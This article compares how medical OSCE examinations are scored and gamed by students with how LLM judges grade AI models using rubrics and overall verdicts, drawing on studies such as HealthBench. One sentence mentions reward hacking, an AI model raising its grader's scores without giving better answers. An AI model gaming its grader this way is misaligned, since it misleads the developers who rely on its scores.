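
In *Managing extremes of assessor judgement within the OSCE*, Fuller, Homer and Pell (2017) investigated three cases of apparently extreme marking. In one, an experienced, trained physician had given very low checklist scores but ordinary global grades, and couldn't explain why. The school replaced each score with the average for other students who had the same grade. As a result, two students who would have failed the whole examination passed. The correction also raised the station's pass mark from 23 to 25, and two more students failed that station. Similar corrections at the physician's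 three other stations produced two more passes overall and one new fail.

In another examination, an examiner read the scale backwards and gave good performances low marks. Both cases were simple errors, and the school could spot the first because it had two measures to compare. Several other examiners looked lenient because they gave nearly everyone top checklist scores, but their global grades separated the students well. Fuller and colleagues blamed those checklists rather than the examiners.

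In the remaining case, 33 weak students took a station as part of a further test, with three examiners on separate circuits. One examiner hardly distinguished between students, and another marked consistently lower than the other two. Checklist scores and global grades were almost uncorrelated. All three examiners were experienced, and the station had worked well before. The school couldn't tell whose marks to trust, so it withdrew the station.

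## How do candidates change their behaviour to suit the scoring?

Candidates usually have a good idea of how examiners will mark them, and many prepare and perform accordingly. Checklists are most vulnerable to memorized routines, while global ratings are most vulnerable to a confident manner. Researchers have documented memorized routines much better than confident manner, partly because most of the examinations they studied used checklists.

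People use "gaming" for several kinds of behaviour, some of them harmless or even useful:

| Behaviour | Example at the chest-pain station | Format most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Studying what earns marks | Memorizing the usual questions about chest pain instead of seeing patients | Checklists |
| Performing for the form | Asking about smoking only because it probably earns a point | Checklists |
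| Learning leaked cases | Hearing from a friend that the patient is having a heart attack | Both |
| Managing the examiner's impression | Stating a guess as if it were a firm diagnosis | Global ratings |

The last column mostly follows from how the formats work, since few studies have compared candidates' behaviour under each.

### Studying what earns marks

Medical schools often design examinations to influence what students study. Newble and Jaeger reported in 1983 that changing a clinical examination altered where students spent their time. This influence becomes a problem when the material that earns marks poorly represents what a doctor needs.

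Lafleur, Côté and Leppink (2015), in *Influences of OSCE design on students' diagnostic reasoning*, ran a randomized experiment on how the design of a station affects the way students study for it. They put 40 medical students into random pairs and filmed each pair preparing for two physical examination stations, with 25 minutes for each. A video at the start told the students what to expect. One station was a *part task*, in which they would demonstrate an examination on a healthy patient, and the other was a *whole task*, in which they would examine a patient with a complaint and look for the diagnosis. One station was about the shoulder and the other about the spine, and the pairs prepared for them in random order.

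Two of the researchers, who were not told which station a pair was expecting, listened for moments when the students connected a diagnosis with a physical sign. Students reasoned about diagnoses more when they expected the whole task. The researchers may sometimes have been able to tell the type of station from the conversation, and they measured what students said while studying, not how well they later examined anyone. But each pair was compared with itself, so the result can't be due to some pairs being keener on diagnosis than others.

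The experiment changed the task and not the scoring, so its result is a good reason to use stations that require a diagnosis, but it is not evidence for either scoring format.

In group interviews, the students also said they gave priority to what they heard on the "student grapevine". If a school changes its score sheet, students may therefore not prepare much differently until they hear about the change from each other.

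Rudland, Wilkinson and colleagues (2008) surveyed fifth-year students at the University of Otago in New Zealand about how they prepared for an OSCE, with an 84% response rate, and held focus groups. Students usually chose topics from the official list of examinable problems, past papers and a booklet of OSCE checklists that an earlier student had put together. They mostly practised on each other and rehearsed routines. One student said, "You can do it at home, I did it with my flatmate," which became part of the paper's title.

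*Factors affecting medical students' attendance on clinical attachments* found no support for the expectation that an OSCE gets students onto the wards to learn. One student quoted in the paper asked why they should come in every day when their year had passed its OSCEs after a year of online teaching.

Practising with a flatmate isn't necessarily a bad way to learn, and Rudland and colleagues considered the extra collaboration an unexpected benefit. In *What Do Medical Students Learn from an OSCE?*, Shahabuddin, Zainuddin and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed behaviour in six focus groups with 35 students in Palu, Indonesia. Students invented cases for one another, practised against a timer and learned to connect symptoms with possible diagnoses. Some also memorized checklists, studied only the cases they expected, or guessed the diagnosis from the standardized patients' predictable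 clues.

Some of the Indonesian students used checklists to assess their own skills, while others memorized them. One said students memorized them because some examiners gave priority to fluent recall. If that was right, replacing the form without changing those examiners' priorities would have done little to reduce memorization. This evidence comes only from what students told a moderator who taught at their own school, which may have encouraged them to emphasize how the checklists helped them learn.

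### Performing for the form

Candidates change their behaviour to suit the scoring when they do something in front of the patient only because it may earn a mark, but a student who has memorized a checklist can still use it thoughtfully.

Observers can't easily tell why a candidate asked a question. Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019) addressed this in *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations* by filming 12 students in 21 simulated consultations and then watching the videos with them. A clinician had completed a checklist during each seven-minute consultation. One student admitted asking some questions because "that would be a mark on the sheet", although they weren't needed for the diagnosis. Another kept asking questions after working out the diagnosis. A third concentrated so hard on the next question that they sometimes didn't take in the patient's answers.

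These admissions complicate the argument that checklists reward thoroughness over expertise. Some students who ask everything may already know the diagnosis and be hiding it to collect the points. An examiner who sees only the questions can't tell them from students who have no idea what is wrong.

The students also looked for clues in the station itself. One assumed that an ECG must show something important, since otherwise nobody would have provided it. Another ticked off "the ECG one" and expected the remaining stations to be about something else. Neither inference would work in a clinic, and changing the score sheet wouldn't stop students from making them.

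In *Scenes, symbols and social roles*, Gormley, Johnston and colleagues (2020) recorded a real examination in Belfast, in which six third-year students each took three history-taking stations. The students cleaned their hands with outstretched arms, sometimes in an exaggerated way. This may have been sensible, because the examiners spent much of their time looking down at their checklists and could have missed a discreet gesture. When short of time, students quickly listed symptoms for the patient to answer yes or no. When one patient mentioned that his father had died of a heart attack at 59, the student looked at a notebook, said sorry and asked whether the patient smoked.

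For *'Why didn't they see my scars?'*, Corrigan, Reid and McKeown (2021) interviewed seven people who played patients at the same university. One had two obvious surgical scars on her abdomen, each over 10 cm long, but a succession of students examined her and announced that there were no scars. They had learned to say this as part of the examination without first looking for scars.

Gormley and colleagues recommend replacing detailed checklists with broader domain scores. Their recordings show the behaviour clearly but don't show that checklists caused it. Students had only five minutes at each station, which would give them reason to hurry under any format. In most stations the simulated patient also gave a global score for the human side of the performance, but the examiner awarded most of the marks. Students tended to look at the examiner first, so adding a global rating may not change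 their behaviour much if it carries little weight.

Few studies have looked at how candidates' beliefs about the scoring method affect their checklist scores and global ratings, as McIlroy, Hodges and colleagues did in 2002. Those beliefs matter for nearly every comparison of the two formats. When an examiner completes both forms for one performance, the candidate may have expected a checklist. If so, the global rating measures how well the candidate seems to perform while trying to earn checklist marks. Candidates who expected only a global rating might ask fewer questions and explain more, so a school that dropped its checklists could get different results from those in the comparisons.

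It is also unclear how much these habits persist after the examination. One of the Belfast patients compared OSCEs to a driving test, for which learners hold the wheel in a way they soon abandon. Gormley and colleagues worry that students will instead come to treat real patients as they treat simulated ones. A student in the study by Witheridge and colleagues used her tick-box questions on her first visit to a general practice, felt that she was overrunning the patient with them, and tried to drop the habit.

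### Leaked cases

Many schools can't examine everyone at once, so they reuse stations over several days, and early candidates can tell later ones what to expect. Such sharing seems common. *Levelling the playing field* cites one study in which 89% of medical students took part in "exam recall", memorizing questions to pass on to others, and notes that as few as 18% consider it unethical, depending on the definition.

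*Gaining an advantage by sitting an OSCE after your peers* (Ghouri, Boachie and colleagues, 2018) reports that the odds of passing a station rose by 20% with each day of the examination, based on 1,505 final-year students at the University of Glasgow over six years. Between the first day and the fifth, the odds would roughly double ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$). A student with a 50% chance of passing a station on the first day would have about a 67% chance on the fifth, while a student with a 95% chance would have about 97.5%. This is one reason weaker students had the most to gain from sitting the exam later, even if they shared no more information than anyone else.

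Ghouri and colleagues thought collusion was the most likely explanation but couldn't show it had happened. Students may also have become used to the examination as the days went by. The researchers thought it unlikely that examiners had grown more lenient, because most worked for no more than half a day.

In 2017, The Herald reported that the University of Glasgow had voided a clinical examination and told about 270 final-year students to resit it, after a handful had shared information on social media. This confirms that students there colluded, but not that collusion caused the pattern in the earlier years. *Order effects in high stakes undergraduate examinations*, which covers five years at another UK medical school, found little evidence that students who started later did consistently better.

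Overall marks can also hide a leak. Ghouri and colleagues describe an earlier two-day examination of 255 third-year students in which the average total did not differ significantly between the days. But the school had changed the slide at a pathology station overnight, and 82 students on the second day lost marks by giving the first day's diagnosis, which they had learned through the leak.

Passing at Glasgow depended on a 20-point checklist, so the study doesn't show how leaks affect global ratings. But the school set the pass mark by the borderline group method, so if leaks raised the checklist scores of later borderline candidates, they also raised the pass mark for students who had received no leaked information.

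Whether a leak distorts checklist scores or global ratings more probably depends on what candidates learn. Candidates who know the checklist can collect every point. Those who know only the diagnosis may skip the questions and lose points on a long checklist, but an examiner giving a global rating could mistake their speed for expertise. At the chest-pain station, a candidate who had heard beforehand that the case was a heart attack would look much like Candidate B.

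*Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination* reports that after the first round of a three-day OSCE in general practice, many students worked faster and drew conclusions from information they had never asked for. Staff at the medical school suspected that students were sharing details of the stations. An examiner can guard against this by asking what in the consultation supports the diagnosis, though a candidate who has been told enough about the station may be able to answer that too.

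### Managing the examiner's impression

Candidates also try to look competent in ways that have little to do with particular items. In interviews by Witheridge and colleagues, one student avoided long silences for fear of seeming not to know what to ask. Another, with no diagnosis in mind, kept asking questions to look as if they knew what to do. Such questions might earn a few checklist points by luck, but under a global rating, looking competent could itself raise the grade.

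One of the simulated patients Corrigan and colleagues interviewed said they would advise students to sound confident even if they didn't know what they were talking about. These patients also gave students a global mark, so the advice came from someone who helped decide the scores. Sounding confident might work on physicians too, since many of the senior doctors who thought aloud for Hyde and colleagues looked for confidence and ease with patients.

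None of these studies measured whether acting confident raises a global rating. A correlation between the two wouldn't settle it, because good candidates have reason to be confident. A better test would have an actor perform the same consultation twice, once confidently and once hesitantly, with the same questions and mistakes, and have different examiners rate each version. Gupta, Howden and colleagues, in *Negotiating the dual role of performer and learner*, studied how students manage impressions, but on clinical placements rather than in a scored examination. Checklists may look easier to game than global ratings partly because researchers can recognize a pointless question more easily than unearned confidence.

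### Should a school publish its marking scheme?

Students can use a published marking scheme to see what the school values, to practise, and to work out what they can ignore. With the ten-item list for the chest-pain station, a student short of time could learn to request an ECG without learning to read one, because only the request earns a point.

A point for the correct diagnosis would help, but only if students couldn't predict the answer. If the trace always showed a heart attack, they could say so without looking. The school would need several versions of the station with different traces, including some normal ones, and would have to keep the day's version secret. The wording of items matters too. If an item gives credit for commenting on scars, students may recite that there are none, but they have to look if it requires them to identify the patient's actual scars.

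Publishing a checklist does less harm when it covers nearly everything that matters, as it can for a fixed procedure such as starting an intravenous line. In a consultation, the right question depends on the patient's last answer, so a student can memorize the whole checklist and still be unable to do the job. Broad domain descriptions, such as "takes an organized history", are harder to memorize, but a weak student learns less from them about how to improve.

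Keeping the scheme secret is a poor alternative. The Otago students had a booklet of checklists anyway, and one student interviewed by Witheridge and colleagues expected full marks from homemade lists. Secrecy mainly disadvantages students without access to such material. A school can publish the skills and the standard it expects while withholding the specific cases.

A school that publishes its checklists can compare checklist scores with global grades before and after publication. If only the checklist scores rise, students have probably learned the list better than the skill, much as an AI model can get higher scores from its grader without giving better answers (*reward hacking*). If both rise, the students may have improved, but the examiners could also have been impressed by more fluent performances. New cases that the published material doesn't cover would be a better test.

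## How do AI graders use checklists and overall verdicts?

When AI developers test what a model writes, they face the same choice between checklists and overall ratings as examiners do. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that grades answers, usually another model's. Developers use one when a question has too many acceptable answers for a program to check against a key, and when there are too many responses for people to read. An *overall verdict* is the judge's single judgment of a whole answer, like an examiner's global rating.

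### One grading run

Suppose a user writes that their father has had chest pain for an hour and is sweating, and asks what to do. To grade a model's reply, an evaluator would:

1. Send the user's message (the *prompt*) to the model and save its answer.
2. Choose a standard for the judge. This may be a *rubric*, which in AI work is often a weighted checklist for one prompt, or a *reference answer*, a good answer prepared in advance. With neither, the judge has only general instructions, such as to rate helpfulness.
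3. Send the prompt, the answer and the standard to the judge in one or more requests, or *calls*.
4. Collect the judge's verdicts, which often come with a sentence or two of explanation.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score for the answer, then average over many prompts to score the model.

If there are several verdicts, an ordinary program does the combining, much as a formula combined the pathologists' ratings in Einhorn's study.

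Some AI graders use both a detailed scoring scheme and a reference answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the grader receives the task, a reference solution and the answer to be graded. It scores the answer on several dimensions and adds the scores into a total out of 100, which is close to a domain-based rating.

### What the judge returns

| Method | The judge's output | Calls needed with four criteria |
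|---|---|---|
| Overall score | One number, such as 7 out of 10 | 1 |
| Pairwise preference | The better of two answers | 1 per pair |
| Whole rubric in one call | Four verdicts | 1 |
| One call per criterion | One verdict per call | 4 |

A pairwise preference can show which of two models does better, but not whether either model's answers are good. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that marking a student's work requires an absolute score. The order of the two answers can also influence the judge, so evaluators often shuffle them.

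The last two methods both produce a verdict on every criterion, but they differ in whether the judge is given the other criteria at the same time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion in its main results, citing the halo effect in human raters and related effects in LLM judges. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, makes separate calls the default for the same reason.

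Separate calls cost more because each one has to include the prompt and the answer. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, made 41,180 calls to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, or about 12 per summary. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, sent all the criteria for a question in one call to save money. With a cheap judge, grading a new model on their 981 conversations costs about $2.10.

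A judge can read a detailed rubric and still grade holistically. In WildBench, an earlier test that Malaquias Junior and colleagues used for comparison, the judge reads a checklist for the task but returns a single score from 1 to 10, much like an examiner who studies a checklist and then gives only a global rating. A judge can also give separate verdicts on criteria as vague as "gives suitable advice". Pairwise preferences can be split up too. The judge in *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares two answers on one criterion at a time, and a program combines the results. How detailed the standard is and how many verdicts the judge gives are therefore separate choices, and a study that finds an advantage for "rubrics" may have changed either or both.

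### The weighted score

When every criterion has a positive weight, the usual score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a panel writes four criteria for the chest-pain prompt:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | 4 | No |
| Explains that these symptoms can mean a heart attack | 2 | Yes |
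| Advises that the father should sit down and rest | 2 | Yes |
| Asks about his medicines and allergies | 2 | Yes |

The answer omits the most important advice and meets everything else, so it scores

$$R = \frac{4 \times 0 + 2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1}{4 + 2 + 2 + 2} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6.$$

With equal weights it would score 0.75, so the weights make some difference. But a one-line answer that only told the user to call an ambulance would score 0.4 and rank lower. For the one-line answer to rank higher, the emergency advice would need a weight above 6, more than the other three criteria together. This is the same problem as with Candidates A and B, and a panel could solve it the same way, by giving zero to any answer without the emergency advice.

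Panels also write negative criteria, which describe faults an answer should not contain. Each fault the judge finds subtracts its points from the numerator. The denominator still counts only positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. If the panel deducts 4 points for advice to wait until morning, an answer that gives this advice and omits the emergency advice would score $(6-4)/10 = 0.2$.

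Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their company's medical assistant. A clinician described a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure was falling despite treatment. The rubric offered 10 points for telling the clinician immediately to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducted 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant earned only the points for fluids and incurred the deduction, so it scored $7 - 10 = -3$ out of 25, or $-0.12$. Without the negative criterion, it would have scored $7/25 = 0.28$. The assistant in effect lost 20 points for one omission, because it missed the 10 points for calling for help and then had 10 more deducted.

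Most evaluators don't report negative scores, but they remove them at different stages. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative answer score to zero. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) averages the answer scores first and adjusts only the average. If a model's two answers score 0.8 and $-0.4$, the first method gives it $(0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4$ and the second gives it 0.2. The first method therefore makes a model that occasionally gives dangerous advice look better than the second does.

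If the judge can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion, Autorubric lets it mark the criterion as one it can't assess. The evaluator chooses whether to leave that criterion out of the calculation, give no credit or give partial credit. If the judge couldn't assess the last criterion in the chest-pain example, the score would be $4/8 = 0.5$ if the evaluator left it out and $4/10 = 0.4$ if the evaluator gave no credit.

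### From single scores to checklists

Before LLM judges, programs scored open-ended text mostly by how many words and phrases it shared with a reference answer. These scores matched human judgment poorly, especially among good systems. MT-Bench, a 2023 test with 80 conversations written by experts, had an LLM judge score each answer from 1 to 10. But a single score gave developers little idea why a model had done well or badly, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers began to divide the judgment into smaller ones, as in InfoBench, which split each instruction into yes-or-no requirements and scored the share that the answer met.

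Chen and colleagues adapt three terms from educational assessment that closely match the medical formats. *Holistic* rubrics produce one overall judgment, like a global rating. *Analytic* rubrics score each of several dimensions, like a domain-based rating. *Atomic* rubrics consist of yes-or-no items, like a binary checklist.

AI graders still use yes-or-no items, graded scales and unordered categories, and Autorubric accepts all three in the same rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most work on LLM judges focuses on overall scores and pairwise preferences, but that separate yes-or-no verdicts have recently been becoming more common. Developers also use those verdicts as rewards when they train models, so training favors responses that satisfy the rubric.

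### HealthBench

The main medical example of checklist grading by AI is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message that the model under test must answer. AI models generated most of the conversations, but physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

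Each criterion is worth between $-10$ and $10$ points. One gives 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Every criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness or instruction following, so an evaluator can report category scores, similar to domain grades, as well as a total. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness.

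The standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which grades one criterion per call. To check it, OpenAI compared its verdicts with 60,896 grades that physicians had given to 29,511 saved answers. The measure of agreement was macro-F1. For the verdict "met", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of times both graders said "met", and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of times only one or only the other did. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met", so a judge can't do well just by giving the commoner verdict every time. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 graded examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

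So the judge agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other, but that standard is not very demanding. Exactly two physicians had graded the answer in 94.1% of cases (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026), so usually nobody could break a tie. The check also covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share. Most HealthBench criteria, including 85% of those that Agnoli and colleagues used, apply to a single conversation, and the check provides no direct evidence about how well GPT-4.1 grades those.

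Physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets such specific criteria either. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, replacing details such as foreign emergency numbers and drug names. Two physicians then independently judged whether an AI model's answers met 911 criteria and agreed on 76% of them. Their kappa was 0.51, compared with 0.64 for the standardized patients and clinicians who marked OSCE checklists.

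OpenAI still uses HealthBench to measure ChatGPT's health answers, but now considers it less useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where further differences in scores are a poor measure of real progress. The card recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot.

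OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. It estimated the effect by running several models at different levels of wordiness, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains. On HealthBench, a model loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000, and gains points at the same rate for shorter answers. This can change which model comes first:

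| HealthBench result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score before adjustment | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| Average length, in characters | 2,313 | 1,760 |
| Score after adjustment | 56.5 | 58.3 |

On HealthBench Professional, Astra led by about 11 points before the adjustment and 13 after it, so the choice mattered much less. The adjustment reduces the reward for saying everything that might earn a point, a habit also seen in OSCE candidates. But it uses an average rate, so it can also penalize a model whose answers are long for good reasons.

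### Matching an OSCE to an AI evaluation

| OSCE | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Model under test |
| Station | Prompt |
| Standardized patient | Prepared messages from a user |
| Examiner | LLM judge |
| Checklist | Rubric |
| Global rating | Overall verdict |
| Circuit of stations | Full set of prompts |

HealthBench doesn't match an OSCE exactly. A standardized patient answers the candidate's questions, but a HealthBench conversation ends with the model's reply, so a model that asks a good question gets no answer to use. An OSCE examiner can also miss an action while looking down at the checklist, but a HealthBench judge can't because it grades a written record.

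The same judge also usually grades every model, so no model gets a stricter judge than another. But a judge with a mistaken standard for good advice will apply it to every prompt, whereas an OSCE examiner usually marks only one station.

An AI evaluation needs many prompts, just as an OSCE needs many stations, because a model may do well on one case and badly on another. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three AI research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's assistant averaged 0.692 and OpenAI's 0.620. Even with that many criteria, the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.05 either side of each average and overlapped.

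The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Halving it would take four times as many similar questions, or 260, and 5,000 would reduce the margin to about 0.006. Adding prompts is much easier than adding stations.

Two systems' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, because the same questions may be hard for both. Comparing the assistants question by question removes that shared variation. On this test, the gap between the top two was significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge ($p = 0.003$) but not with Gemini 3 Flash ($p = 0.219$). Both judges ranked Google's assistant first. More questions might have made the gap significant under both, but they wouldn't correct an error that a judge makes on every question.

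## Are AI graders more accurate with a checklist or an overall verdict?

A checklist helps an LLM grader most when the right grade depends on noticing what an answer leaves out. If the grader has an official answer to compare with, detailed criteria may add little. When AI has marked medical students, it has usually agreed with examiners more closely on checklist items than on broad ratings, but the examiners also often disagreed with one another on those ratings.

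### Listing what an answer says or what it should say

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways of grading an answer against a reference answer. The judge decided whether the reference supported the answer fully, partially or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three public datasets and prepared two answers to each question, which made 400 answers per dataset. One answer was always a word-for-word copy of the reference. The other depended on the dataset:

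- TruthfulQA has questions that tempt people into false beliefs, and the other answer was typically a common misconception.
- ASQA has ambiguous questions, so the reference answers several readings of each one. The other answer covered only the first half of those readings.
- QAMPARI has questions with a list of correct answers, and the other answer gave only the first half of the list.

The judge graded each answer in a single call. In one design, it split the answer into separate claims and checked each against the reference. In another, it split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one. A combined design did both. The last design was a holistic rubric, which told the judge to consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing any claims. GPT-4.1, the standard judge for HealthBench, gave the right label this often:

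| Design | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| Holistic rubric | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| Split the reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Split both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% |

The other judges showed the same pattern on ASQA. Compared with the holistic rubric, splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate, and splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. When GPT-4.1 split the answer, it did little better than the 50% a judge would have scored by accepting every answer. It recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers that way, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

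The reason is that a list of what an answer says can't show what it leaves out. Suppose the reference for the father with chest pain makes three points: call emergency services, these symptoms can mean a heart attack, and he should sit down. An answer makes only the last two. A judge that splits the answer lists two claims, finds both in the reference and calls the answer fully supported. A judge that splits the reference lists three and finds that one is missing. If $A$ is the set of claims in the answer and $R$ the set in the reference, the two judges are in effect calculating

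$$\frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|} = \frac{2}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Checking the first list more carefully wouldn't help, because the missing advice isn't on it. A holistic judge makes neither list but still reads the reference, so it might notice that the advice is missing.

A misconception is a different kind of fault because the false claim appears in the answer. Splitting the answer makes the judge compare that claim directly with the reference. On TruthfulQA, splitting was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric for all four judges and significantly more accurate for two of them, by about three points.

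An OSCE checklist, like most AI rubrics, works like the split reference because someone lists the required points before seeing the performance. Zhang's poor results for splitting the answer therefore don't count against such checklists. But a judge that only looks for required points can miss a dangerous addition. The main experiment couldn't have detected this weakness because none of its constructed answers was complete but also included a false claim. Negative criteria, like those in HealthBench, are one remedy.

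Splitting both was less accurate on ASQA than splitting only the reference, and it used about a third more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. Splitting only the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic rubric on ASQA and 63% to 69% more on QAMPARI, where the holistic rubric was already almost perfect.

The comparison slightly favored the holistic rubric, which mentioned completeness when the main prompt for splitting the answer did not. On 50 of the ASQA answers, Zhang tried a splitting prompt that asked for completeness. Claude Opus 4.6 still did worse with that prompt, getting 78% right, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic rubric.

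### Whether omissions should count

Zhang's constructed labels mark every omission as a fault, even if everything in the answer is true. To check them, Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and disagreed with nine of the constructed labels. All nine were for incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered good enough to count as fully supported. One gave the date the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution was ratified, December 6, 1865, but omitted the amendment's passage, which the reference also covered.

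The hand labels reversed the order of the designs:

| GPT-4.1's correct verdicts out of 60 | Constructed labels | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 49 | 54 |
| Holistic rubric | 50 | 53 |
| Split the reference | 56 | 51 |

The methods ranked in the same order for the other two judges in this check under the hand labels. But splitting the answer and the holistic rubric differed by only one or two answers, and Zhang did all the labelling, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts, so the check doesn't show that splitting the answer is better. Still, it makes sense that a judge good at finding omissions would lose points when the omissions don't matter.

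A further test supports this. Zhang had two models write ordinary answers to 50 ASQA questions. Judges that split the reference answer into items accepted only 16% to 38% of these answers as complete. Some of the answers probably were incomplete, but a judge can apply a list accurately even when the list is too strict. A developer who used this design to grade a chatbot would therefore need to be sure that everything in the reference was worth requiring.

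### Taking the marking scheme apart

Zhang's judges always had a reference answer, except in one small check. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the marking scheme to see which ones an AI grader needed. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects, at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of these six versions then graded every answer three times, along with a blank answer sheet and a supposedly perfect sheet of official answers, for a total of 3,456 grades.

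The grades depended far more on the answer than on the judge. Lin attributes 95.6% of the variance in scores to which answer was being graded, 0.2% to which judge graded it, and the rest to judges disagreeing about particular answers. In the British physicians' examination, examiners accounted for 12%. However, the AI answers covered 24 different questions, so part of the 95.6% presumably arises because some questions were harder than others.

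More reasoning effort improved Luna's answers but barely changed its grading. Its answers earned 79.0% of full marks at low effort and 93.4% at high effort, while the average mark it gave as a judge rose by only 0.1% of full marks. Six versions of more expensive models gave much the same marks as the cheap judges.

Lin then had the six original judges regrade the answers to 12 of the questions with less guidance. The full marking scheme included the examining board's official answer, if it had published one, and criteria that set a mark for each level of performance. Lin first removed the criteria, so the judges marked each answer by comparing it with the official one, and then removed the official answer too. Lin again measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC).

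| What the judge received | Agreement between judges (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no real difference to agreement, although the average mark rose by 1.6% of full marks. Without the official answer, agreement fell sharply and marks rose by 7.4% of full marks. Agreement fell most on questions the judges couldn't easily answer themselves. On a mathematics question, they still separated good answers from bad about as well as before, presumably because they could work out the solution.

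These results are a good reason to give an AI grader an official answer when one exists, but they are weaker evidence about essays. For three essay questions out of the 12, the examining boards had published no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with neither an official answer nor criteria to grade against. The finding that an official answer can replace the criteria therefore rests on the other nine questions, most of which asked for a short answer or a drawing.

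The judges gave the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average, so their marks were sensible at the extremes. The criteria might have brought the marks in between closer to a human examiner's, but this experiment couldn't have detected that because no human examiner marked any of the answers.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

Developers who keep a checklist still have to decide whether to send the judge its criteria separately or together. The main argument for separate calls is that they should prevent a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested both methods against human labels, using three cheap judges and nine sets of answers, essays and conversations. The judges gave a verdict on each of 5,003 text-criterion pairs. The study compares two ways of using a checklist and does not test an overall verdict.

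With three judges and nine sets, there were 27 comparisons. Only four showed a significant difference in accuracy, and they were split evenly:

| Judge | Set | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Essays by learners of English | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Essays by learners of English | 29.8% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Long answers to questions | 71.6% | 66.3% |
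| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Assistants' replies | 54.6% | 50.1% |

Another 16 comparisons counted as equal to within five points, and seven were inconclusive. On HealthBench, the two methods differed by half a point or less for every judge. But this test used only two HealthBench criteria per answer, which left little room for a halo effect.

The judges that improved on the essays were far too strict. Luna's marks averaged 1.28 levels below the human labels when it judged one criterion at a time, and 1.05 levels below with the whole rubric. It still gave the right level for only a fifth of the criteria. The researchers ran the whole-rubric test eight days after the single-criterion test, so an unannounced change to the models could explain some of the difference.

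Separate calls cost 1.82 times as much for Luna and 1.79 times as much for Gemini, and this evidence suggests that the extra money buys little accuracy. The halo effect could still distort total scores in a way that accuracy on single criteria doesn't show. If a judge makes two mistakes on an answer in opposite directions, they cancel out in the total. If a good overall impression leads it to make both in the answer's favour, they add up, and the total is further off even though accuracy is the same.

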